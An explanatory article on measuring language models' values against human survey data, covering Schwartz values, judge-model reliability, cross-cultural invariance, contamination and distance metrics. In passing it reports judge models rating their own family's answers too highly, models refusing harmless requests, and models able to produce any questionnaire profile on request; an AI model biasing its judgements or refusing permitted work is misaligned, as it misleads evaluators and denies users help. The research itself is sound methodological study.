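# Measuring the values of language models against human data, and the limits of letting models judge

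## What counts as evidence of a model's values

People use large language models, computer programs that reply to text with text, for advice as well as facts. Advice about a marriage or a career gives some considerations more weight than others, whether or not it names them. Measuring a model's values means finding out which considerations its output favours, how consistently it favours them, and how that pattern compares with what people value.

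A researcher can measure a model's values using only models, by asking the model under study (the subject model) about them or having a second model (the judge model) grade its replies. It takes more work to base the measurement on human reference data, meaning people's survey answers, ratings or choices.

"The values of a model" can mean at least three things: what the model states when asked, what its ordinary replies express, and what it chooses in a task. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the second meaning. It defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. It identifies values from observable output and makes no claim about the model's inner workings. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses the third meaning. It draws on a set of 1,360 everyday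 dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of values attached to each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to honesty, courage and empathy, and silence to independence and privacy, so a model that picks disclosure is counted as preferring the first list.

A model's stated values can differ from those reflected in its advice or choices. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests for this gap. For each scenario, the model marks each of ten values as one to encourage (+1), leave neutral (0) or discourage (−1). It also writes advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. The literature review in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of stated values with choices found substantial divergence. A claim such as "this model values honesty" is therefore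 incomplete unless the researcher says how they reached it.

### The ten Schwartz values

Many studies of models take their vocabulary from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. His theory names ten values and derives them from individuals' biological needs and the needs of social interaction and group survival.

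| Value | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
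| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people close to oneself | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and care for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

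The ten form a circle. Neighbours on it are compatible, and values on opposite sides conflict, so that the pursuit of novelty tends to undermine time-honoured custom. Schwartz found evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Because values trade off against each other, their order matters more than their absolute level, and a respondent who calls all ten very important has revealed little. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, a benchmark for model values, therefore adapt a correction from Schwartz's work on people:

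value score = (average rating of the items for that value) − (average rating of all items)

If a model averages 5.0 on Security items, 5.5 on Self-Direction items and 4.8 overall, its corrected scores are +0.2 for Security and +0.7 for Self-Direction. Subtracting the overall average removes the effect of a general tendency to give high ratings.

The standard instrument is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two, such as someone for whom having a good time is important (Hedonism), and respondents mark how much that person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that the method assumes people can recognise their own values by comparing themselves with others, even when they have no abstract idea of those values.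 This assumption is reasonable for people, but it is much less clear what a language model compares the portrait with.

The PVQ comes in a 21-item version, which takes most people two to five minutes, and a 40-item version. The European Social Survey used the 21 items for its first eleven rounds. From Round 12 (2025–26) it uses a new 20-item scale with shorter, gender-neutral statements. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn against comparing old scores directly with new ones. Comparing a model's answers with the older human data therefore requires giving the model the older wording.

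### One question, four sources of evidence

Suppose a user is bored with a permanent job at an insurance company and asks a model whether to leave and open a design studio. The model replies that the user should have a year's savings and a first client before resigning, but that the wish to work independently deserves weight. In Schwartz's terms, the reply balances Security against Self-Direction and Stimulation, which are on the opposite side of his circle of values. A researcher can look for evidence of this model's values in four places.

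The researcher can collect a self-report instead of examining the model's reply to a user. For example, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) describes someone who cares about living in safe surroundings, and the model answers "somewhat like me". This takes very little effort, but what the model says about itself may be unrelated to the advice the user got.

A judge model reads the subject model's advice and scores it for each value, for example 4 out of 5 for Security and 3 for Self-Direction. These scores depend both on the advice and on what the judge has learned to associate with words such as "security", and the output doesn't show how much each contributed.

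Human annotators can label the same reply. If two mark Security and one marks Self-Direction, the split shows that the text supports more than one reading. But annotators record the value they perceive in a text, which may differ from the value held by people who agree with it.

The remaining evidence is data on what people themselves value or do. Researchers could ask employees in a survey whether they would give up a secure job, or count how many did. Han and colleagues connect such data to the text by asking people how similar a reply is to their own thoughts and having them fill in the PVQ.

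The four sources may well disagree about the insurance clerk. The model could describe itself as adventurous while the judge scores its advice as cautious, and security-minded readers might reject the same advice as reckless because it treats resignation as an option. "Ground truth" about values can only mean a record of what people value or do, not a right answer as in arithmetic. Only the last of the four sources supplies such a record.

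### Reliability and validity

How useful any of this evidence is depends on its reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers say it does. Researchers often estimate internal consistency, one aspect of reliability, with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as answers to items on the same topic correlate more strongly. Han and colleagues cite .70 as the conventional minimum.

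A measurement can be reliable without being valid, and language models are an unusually clear example. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers fell into five stable factors with high internal consistency (alphas of at least .930). Then 151 people rated a sample of the models' open-ended replies on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The highest was .40, for verbosity, but its margin of error included zero. Noise in the human ratings does not account for this result, because those ratings correlated .51 with the ratings of a panel of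 judge models.

People score lower than models on internal consistency. Schwartz reports an average alpha of .57 for the 21-item PVQ and .64 for the 40-item version. Much of the difference comes from scale length, since the short PVQ has about two items per value and Contreras's factors have between 10 and 29. Even so, a consistent questionnaire profile is easy to get from a model and is weak evidence of how the model will advise the clerk.

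### Judge models and why they spread

Judging takes three common forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge compares two replies to the clerk's question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one reply. With a rubric, it checks the reply against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentions savings, asks about dependants and acknowledges the wish for independence. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in legal consultations, uses a panel of judge models to apply rubrics and had ten legal experts check a sample of 422 rubric items.

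In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*: ten models make 45 pairs per question, and fifty make 1,225. Single scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. A rubric narrows the judge's task by moving the value judgement to the person who writes the rubric, since including "asks about dependants" is already a decision about what good advice contains.

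Researchers and companies adopted model judges to save time and money. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". In research on search engines, assessors once marked by hand which documents answer a query. Models now produce these labels almost instantly, and Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models for this in Bing.

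Early agreement figures also encouraged the use of models as judges. Zheng and colleagues took 80 questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the votes of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties out, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The result was real but narrower than its later reputation. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so the overall figure depends on how easy the comparisons are. The votes also concerned general helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety. Their results therefore don't show that a model can tell values such as Security and Conformity apart.

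### Models that mark themselves

Evaluation by models can turn back on itself in three ways, and they need different remedies.

In self-report a model rates itself. The remedy is to look at its behaviour.

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own answers, or those of its model family, higher than they deserve. Dietz and colleagues call this "LLM narcissism". Even without this bias, a judge from the same family as the model being studied may share that model's concept of a value. In *Values in the Wild*, for example, Huang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract values from 308,210 conversations between users and Claude models. Human reviewers found that the extracted values represented the conversations accurately 98.8% of the time. This rules out gross error, but it is weaker evidence that people would have chosen the same labels, because agreeing with a plausible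 label is easier than producing one unaided.

Circular validation happens when a researcher checks a judge only against other models. If two judges both score the clerk's reply 4 for Security, they may agree because the score is right, but their agreement could equally come from similar training data. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, the judges GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other on 96.3% of the replies that both had validly judged. On a smaller sample, they agreed with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 90.8% and 91.5% of replies, respectively. The gap is modest, but comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed it.

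*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests how well models check BLiMP, a grammar benchmark made of sentence pairs in which one sentence is meant to be correct. Models that chose between the two sentences matched the human majority on about 94 to 95% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs whose intended answer humans dispute, while a single person caught 47%. These misses barely affected overall agreement because only about one pair in eighteen is disputed. Disputed items are far more common among questions about values than in grammar.

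Contreras found a hint of the same problem. On the factor called Responsiveness, roughly how far a model adapts to and engages with the user, self-reports correlated .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same models. A researcher with no human raters would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The finding is suggestive at best, since it rests on 25 models and a single uncorrected test (p = .04). But if the judges do share a bias, adding more of them would not help, because averaging cannot remove a bias they all have.

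The solution is to have people decide the point being tested. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests whether judges react when an edit to a text should change the verdict. Human annotators decide which edits qualify, because if a model decided, the experiment would test a model against itself.

### Why values are harder than arithmetic

All of this would matter less if a judge's mistakes were easy to see, as they are in mathematics. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, it accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. The failures fell to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on a larger scale, using pairs of answers of which one is objectively correct. A judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. Both judges are old models now, but the method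 still applies, because it tests a judge against an answer key that anyone can check.

When a model judges values, there is no answer key to check its scores against. If it gives cautious advice a high score because its own training favoured caution, that score looks the same as an accurate one. *Blind Refusal* (2026) shows how this problem grows as labels become more evaluative. Its judge model classified replies to users who wanted help getting round unjust or absurd rules, and two people reviewed 200 cases. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa with the two reviewers was .89 and .93 on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused, but .56 and .50 on harm, because the judge found harm more often than they did. Without the human review, the harm labels would have looked as reliable as the others.

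### Describing values and prescribing them

Human data can show that a judge model disagrees with people, but not that the people are right. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) distinguishes descriptive evaluation, which covers what a model is and which values it enacts, from prescriptive evaluation, which covers what it ought to be. Johnson's benchmark compares a model's answers with those that people in many countries gave to the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexuals as neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. This is a descriptive finding, and deciding whether it is a defect requires a moral view that the survey does not contain.

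The same holds for the clerk. If 70% of employees in a survey would keep the secure job, a model that recommends leaving departs from the majority. The majority may be timid, or they may have good reasons for caution, such as mortgages. But with a survey, critics know which population the model is being compared with and can argue for a different one. This is hard to do when the standard is whatever a judge model absorbed in training.

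## Choosing the human data to compare with

The choice of human data limits what a comparison can show. Researchers mostly choose among general surveys of values, people's ratings of model replies, and people's judgements about concrete cases. In the case of the clerk who wants to leave the insurance company, a survey would show how much people value security in general, ratings would show whether people liked the model's advice, and a case judgement might show how many months of savings people think someone should have before resigning. A model could match people on any one of these and differ from them on the other two.

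### Value surveys and the World Values Benchmark

Since 1981 the World Values Survey has asked national samples around the world largely the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. The European Social Survey covers a smaller region. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks more about current issues. Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic combined 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from the World Values Survey, according to Johnson's review of earlier work. Researchers can use such data to show that a model's answers to certain questions are closer to one population's answers than to another's. They can't draw direct conclusions about the model's advice, because the respondents were describing themselves, not advising anyone.

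Johnson developed the World Values Benchmark at Google in 2022–23 and published it in 2026 in a doctoral thesis. Johnson's case for it begins by criticizing benchmarks that set a moral standard. ETHICS, a widely used test, claims to measure "shared human values", but it relies on crowdworkers and on scenarios from a Reddit forum where users judge one another's disputes, and its paper explains much of this in an appendix. A model can therefore fail by disagreeing with a small group that few readers could identify. Johnson's descriptive approach sets no pass mark and lets the people affected decide whether a model's position is acceptable.

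Johnson compares whole distributions of answers, because an average can hide a minority. On abortion, 12% of French respondents chose "always justifiable", an answer to which Google's model PaLM gave a probability of 0.5%. To get such probabilities, Johnson wrote 6 to 20 paraphrases of each survey question, read off the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, and averaged the results. PaLM favoured some phrases, such as "very important", whatever the question. Johnson estimated this default preference and divided it out:

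adjusted probability of an answer ∝ (probability given the question) ÷ (default probability of that answer)

Suppose a model gives "important" 80% and "not important" 20% on some question, but 60% and 40% when there is no question. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 1.33 and 0.5, which become 73% and 27% when rescaled to add up to 100%.

This adjustment is open to dispute. The corrected profile describes associations in the model, not the unadjusted answers that users read, a trade-off Johnson openly accepts. The thesis also describes the step inconsistently. In one passage Johnson uses the division above, but in another Johnson replaces the model's default with a human one from the survey, which would pull the model's answers towards the data they are being compared with.

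On single questions, PaLM's answers were often closest to those of the United States, for example on belief in hell and on abortion. But when Johnson placed it on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which condenses ten survey questions into two axes (traditional against secular values, and survival against self-expression), it landed near Spain and Luxembourg. Which country's values a model's answers most resemble therefore depends on the questions chosen and how the answers are combined. It also depends on the corrections, since the paraphrases and the adjustment together moved the larger PaLM model from 0.35 to 0.78 on the traditional–secular axis.

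A comparison without a normative target still depends on the researcher's judgement. Johnson chose ten countries for the initial tests, favoured questions on which countries differ, and added some on which the United States differs from similar countries. A different selection might have changed the result for PaLM. Critics can rerun the comparison with other choices, but only on current models, since Google has retired the versions Johnson tested.

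### People's ratings of model replies

Human data used to support a claim about models' replies must come from people who have read such replies. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose their own subjects but were encouraged to discuss personal values and controversies. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Before the conversations, they had filled in a questionnaire about what they wanted from a model in general.

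A survey about what people want from AI cannot replace ratings of what it writes. Participants' general wishes correlated only weakly with the feedback they gave on actual conversations, which Kirk and colleagues suggest may be due to the topic, the models or the design of the task. In the questionnaire, most participants agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter (averages of 86 to 89 out of 100), but their views on whether a model should reflect their values varied widely around an average of 54.

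Ratings are evidence that people like the raters preferred one reply to another, but they don't identify the value that the reply expressed. A rater may mark down cautious advice for being cautious or for being dull. PRISM participants also picked their own topics, so a difference between two groups' ratings may come from the topics.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI fixed the topics in advance. About 1,000 people each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four replies to each. The company wanted to know whether the public agrees with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and it reported agreement of about 80%. Participants did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, apply it to the same replies, and the 80% measures agreement between the participants' rankings and the model's. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences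 probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's tastes.

A ranking also doesn't show why people prefer one reply to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released criteria for a good reply to each of 986 prompts, which the same participants wrote and weighted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another was to include Islamic context. A ranking alone would have hidden this conflict. In a follow-up with 982 raters and 140 of the prompts, individual raters preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The criteria matched the crowd's averaged ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they describe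 the crowd's overall preferences better than those of individual raters.

### Judgements on concrete cases

Researchers can also give people and models the same case and compare their verdicts. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, did this with the legal standard of reasonableness, which has no exact answer and often depends on what ordinary people think. They asked 25 questions with numerical answers, such as how many minutes a traffic stop should take or how many hours' notice a landlord should give. About half of the 500 participants gave a reasonable number, and the rest gave an ideal one. Each of 26 models answered the "reasonable" version of every question 20 times.

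The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but often varied less. The spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and on the landlord's notice most models answered 24 hours. On 19 questions the models also leaned significantly higher or lower than people, usually by a moderate amount. A few gaps were large:

| Question | Median, people | Median, models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
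| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of profits a car maker spends on extra safety | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues interpret these figures as a lean towards government and companies. The data support specific claims, such as that the models would let the state detain immigrants for longer than the participants would. They are weaker evidence that the models hold a pro-government value. US law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, so the models may have recalled a statute. Patel and colleagues also observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. To establish a pro-government value, a researcher would need cases where no statute sets the figure.

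The models' overall pattern of answers was also slightly closer to that of white, male, older and more educated participants than to that of other groups, but these differences rarely appeared on single questions.

### Who answered, when and in which language

| Data | Who answered | When | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, wave 7 | Random national samples of adults | About 2017–2022 | Each country's official languages |
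| European Social Survey, round 11 | 50,116 residents aged 15 and over, in 29 European countries and Israel | 2023–24 | National languages |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid volunteers, born in 75 countries | Late 2023 | English |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 recruits living in 19 countries | Published 2025 | English prompts, reasons in any native language |
| Reasonableness study | 500 paid volunteers | Published 2026 | English |

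Of these, only the two general surveys support claims about whole populations. Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US participants to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and still found some skew. People who take paid online surveys may also differ from the rest of the population in ways the census doesn't measure, including their values.

Random samples also need correcting, because some groups respond less often than others. The European Social Survey supplies weights for this. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) apply these weights when comparing ten models with the survey's respondents. They leave out the weights for population size so that the largest countries don't dominate the results. A researcher who wanted to describe the average European would have to include the population weights.

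Sources disagree on the dates and coverage of the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Johnson gives 2017–21 and 80 countries, while *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives 2018–23 and 66 countries. Anyone using the survey should therefore state which release of the data they took. Some of the interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the oldest answers are now about nine years old, so a difference between a model's answers and a country's may be partly due to when the interviews were held.

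Language adds a further mismatch. Interviewers for the World Values Survey use each country's official languages, but Johnson prompted models only in English, as did Wightman and colleagues. Johnson had a sound reason, which was the worry that machine translation would shift the meaning of the questions. But prompting only in English means comparing a model's English answers with answers that people gave in Japanese or Persian. A finding that the model is far from Iranian opinion may not hold when an Iranian writes to it in Persian.

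### Whether a question means the same everywhere

Even with a faithful translation, people in different countries may use a question differently. Survey researchers test for measurement invariance, meaning that a question relates to the underlying value in the same way in every group. In a simple form they model each answer as:

answer = baseline + (loading × value) + error

Configural invariance means that the same questions go with the same values in every country. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, where a loading is how strongly an answer depends on the value. Researchers need this to compare how a value relates to age or voting. Scalar invariance adds equal baselines, and without it they cannot safely compare averages.

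Suppose people in two countries value security equally, at 3, and the security items have a loading of 1, but people in the second country rate every portrait half a point more like themselves. The average scores are then 3.0 and 3.5. A model that scores 3.4 looks closer to the second country only because people there give every portrait higher ratings.

Wightman and colleagues cite a warning by Alemán and Woods (2016) that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Johnson defends the Inglehart–Welzel axes partly by their correlations of .92 and .95 between successive waves. Those correlations show stability over time, but they don't establish whether the questions measure the same thing in Nigeria and Japan.

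Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that failed tests of measurement invariance are inconclusive and inconsequential. They see a value index as formative, meaning that its questions jointly define it, much as income and education might define social status, and need not all reflect one underlying attitude. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) replies that they give too little theoretical reason for treating values this way. The formative view may justify an index as a summary, but the claim that a model is closer to Vietnam than to the Netherlands still assumes that the same answer means much the same in both.

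The short PVQ has done better, though not perfectly. Earlier studies that Wightman and colleagues cite found metric invariance in the European Social Survey. Davidov, Algesheimer and colleagues tested for approximate rather than exact invariance in *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values*, using 274,447 respondents from 15 countries over six rounds. Openness to change and self-enhancement passed in almost all rounds. Self-transcendence and conservation passed only among some of the countries, so anyone who ranks a model's conservation score among national averages should first check that those countries are comparable.

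Cieciuch and Davidov tested the 40-item version on 1,204 people in Poland and Germany. All the values except Stimulation reached partial scalar invariance, meaning that some but not all baselines are equal in the two countries. However, the countries are neighbours, so this is a fairly easy test.

### Whether the model has seen the questionnaire

The 40-item PVQ has a different drawback: it is among the questionnaires that models know best. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on it and on three questionnaires about personality, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The results, averaged over the four, were:

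| Task | Average model | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item from its number (similarity to the original) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a short definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's missing key word | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Say which trait or value an item measures (F1 score, maximum 1) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing among five traits |
| Answer so as to hit a given score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale |

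The average model thus shows little sign of having memorised items by their number, while GPT-5 has clearly memorised a good deal. Sorting items and hitting target scores are weaker evidence of memorisation, because anyone who reads that a person likes to have a good time can connect this with pleasure and work out which answer gives a high score, without having seen the PVQ. These two tasks do show that a capable model can produce almost any profile on request. The experiment did not test whether models shape their answers when nobody asks them to.

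Models may also have been trained on the published results. A model trained on reports of a country's typical answers could reproduce them without showing the same tendency in its advice. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey over the World Values Survey partly because the latter's long history and repeated use in testing models make memorisation likely. Their choice reduces this risk only partly at best, because the European survey has run since 2002 and its 21 value items are a shortened version of the PVQ.

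### Answers with no opinion behind them

Sampling, invariance and contamination checks all assume that respondents had a view to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's ratings of replies. They start from a 1964 study by Converse, which found that on several political issues, people's answers barely predicted their answers to the same question later. Many apparently had no opinion and replied anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such replies non-attitudes.

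Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response: genuine preferences, non-attitudes, preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and artefacts of the task, such as careless reading. To tell them apart, they propose repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and asking several questions about the same value. Answers that reflect a genuine preference should stay consistent throughout. These tests don't detect when some raters consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and others take it to mean comforting. Researchers need invariance tests or interviews to find such differences.

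In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges in which the same person had rated both. In 136 pairs (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 conflicts over identical text as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the same rater's scores for equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons.

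The instability is real, but the non-attitude labels are less certain. Ghafouri and colleagues found that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows from their definition, which relies partly on the content giving no basis for a preference. PRISM participants also saw several opening replies side by side, so they might have scored the same greeting differently depending on whether the other replies were better or worse.

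In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The remaining raters are not necessarily better judges. Someone who scores nearly everything above 90 will look consistent, so such a filter may simply favour strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves models trained on the data.

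One response to these problems is to collect better human data, which Ghafouri and colleagues largely support. They want to keep human feedback and suggest inexpensive checks, such as repeating a small share of the items. Replacing people with a judge model trained on the same kind of ratings would not avoid the problem, and unstable labels are also a poor standard for testing a judge. A "don't know" option, a retest and clearer criteria should remove some of the guesswork. In the clerk's case, they would help distinguish employees with a settled view about secure work from those who ticked a box to finish the survey.

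Some participants have no opinion on a question until they are asked about it. OpenAI lists more context and more time for deliberation among the improvements its own survey needs, but for these participants, the changes would help form an opinion rather than uncover an existing one. Their answers are still useful as evidence of what people conclude after reflection, which may differ from what they would say or do on an ordinary day.

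## Measuring how far a model's answers lie from people's

Once researchers have chosen a survey, they can put its questions to a model and calculate how far the model's answers are from people's. The procedure has five steps.

1. Select the questions. Researchers usually keep those about values and opinions and drop those that make no sense for a model, such as questions about income or health. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, also changed "your life" to "human life" in items from the World Values Survey so that models would refuse less often. The models then answered a slightly different question from the one people had answered.
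2. Ask the model each question many times, because it picks its words partly at random. In Libovický's tests the average answer settled after about 100 runs, and the full spread of answers only after several hundred. Most earlier studies used between 1 and 10. Where a developer discloses the probability of each possible next word, researchers can read off the spread directly.
3. Turn the replies into points on the survey's scale. Refusals have no place on a scale, and neither do some evasive options. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared refusals separately. If the options were "very good", "very bad" and "neither", they coded them as 1, 2 and 1.5.
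4. Compute a distance between the model's answers and people's for each question, and average over the questions.
5. Compute the same distance between groups of people. A distance of 0.02 means little until one knows how far apart Britons and Americans are.

The prompt's wording and the way the researcher samples replies also affect the result. Even with those fixed, choosing a different distance measure can reverse the result.

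### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure compares averages. After rescaling all answers to run from 0 to 1, the researcher computes:

mean squared difference = average over questions of (model's average answer − people's average answer)²

Libovický found values from 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom to 0.069 between Germany and Iran, which gives a sense of what counts as a large difference.

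Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole spread of answers. If p is the share of people who choose an option and q is the share of the model's answers that fall on it, then:

KL divergence from people to model = sum over options of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. It rises steeply when the model rarely gives an answer that many people give, which is why Johnson uses it to find neglected minority views. If the model never gives an answer that some people chose, q is 0 and the divergence is infinite. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* avoids infinite values by mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into every set of answers.

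KL divergence also ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model that always says "a fair amount" would then count as no closer than one that always says "not at all". They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. *ChronoCulture* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge across time, computes it from cumulative shares. With F(k) as the share of answers at point k or lower, on a scale with N points one step apart:

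W = sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of |F(k) for people − F(k) for the model|

representativeness = average over questions of 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

A score of 1 means that the model's answers have the same distribution as people's, and 0 means that all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's are at the other.

The last measure starts from individuals. Wightman and colleagues compare each person's answer, a, with the model's most frequent answer, b:

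per-person score = 1 − |a − b| ÷ R

R is the number of answer options. The score is averaged over questions, and then over the people in a group. Because the formula divides by R rather than R − 1, the score never reaches 0, and the worst possible score on a four-point question is 0.25. Like the Wasserstein distance, the score treats all steps on the scale as equally large.

### One question, worked through

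Suppose a survey asks how important job security is, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Of the people asked, 10% answer 1, 20% answer 2, 40% answer 3 and 30% answer 4. A model answers 3 every time.

People's average is 2.9, so the averages differ by only 0.1. On the rescaled answers, the squared difference is about 0.001, far below the 0.009 between Americans and Britons.

The cumulative shares up to points 1, 2 and 3 are 10%, 30% and 70% for people, and 0%, 0% and 100% for the model. The gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to a Wasserstein distance of 0.7, so representativeness is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 3 = 0.77.

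For the per-person score, 40% of people give the same answer as the model, 50% are one step away and 10% are two steps away. The average gap is again 0.7, and the score is 1 − 0.7 ÷ 4 = 0.825. When a model gives only one answer, the Wasserstein distance equals people's average distance from that answer, so the two calculations differ only in the divisor.

The KL divergence from people to model is infinite because the model never answers 1, 2 or 4. Mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the model's answers gives a divergence of about 2.3, while mixing in 0.1% gives about 3.7, so the result depends largely on the size of the correction.

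It helps to compare this model with two others, one whose answers split exactly as people's do and one that picks an option at random:

| Measure | Always answers 3 | Splits as people do | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.001 | 0 | 0.018 |
| KL divergence, people to model | Infinite | 0 | 0.11 |
| Representativeness | 0.77 | 1 | 0.87 |
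| Per-person score, averaged over all the model's answers | 0.825 | 0.745 | 0.70 |

A model can match people's average answer without reproducing their disagreement. If half of the people answer 1 on a five-point scale and half answer 5, a model that always answers 3 matches their average, although nobody gave that answer.

The per-person score is lower for the model that reproduces people's disagreement than for the one that erases it. Moving a model's answer up one step brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone else, so the move raises the score only while more than half of the people are above. The score is therefore highest for a model that always gives the median answer, which here is 3. Taking the model's most frequent answer, as Wightman and colleagues do, removes the penalty for variety but also hides the variety, so the first two models in the table would both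 get 0.825. The score is a reasonable measure of how close a model's usual answer is to a typical user's, but it can't show whether the model reflects a population's range of views.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) describes a similar weakness in a test of whether a model's answer is more typical than a randomly chosen person's. A model that gives only the most common answer does well on this test.

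The measures also disagree on real data. Libovický compared Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, with American respondents. In one set-up, the mean squared difference between them was 0.059, slightly less than that between Germany and Iran, but the KL divergence was 1.47, more than three times that between the two countries (0.44). Across set-ups and countries, the two measures correlated at .83 for one model and only .28 for Llama 3. Neither measure captures whether answers to different questions correlate as people's do, so Libovický proposes a separate measure for this.

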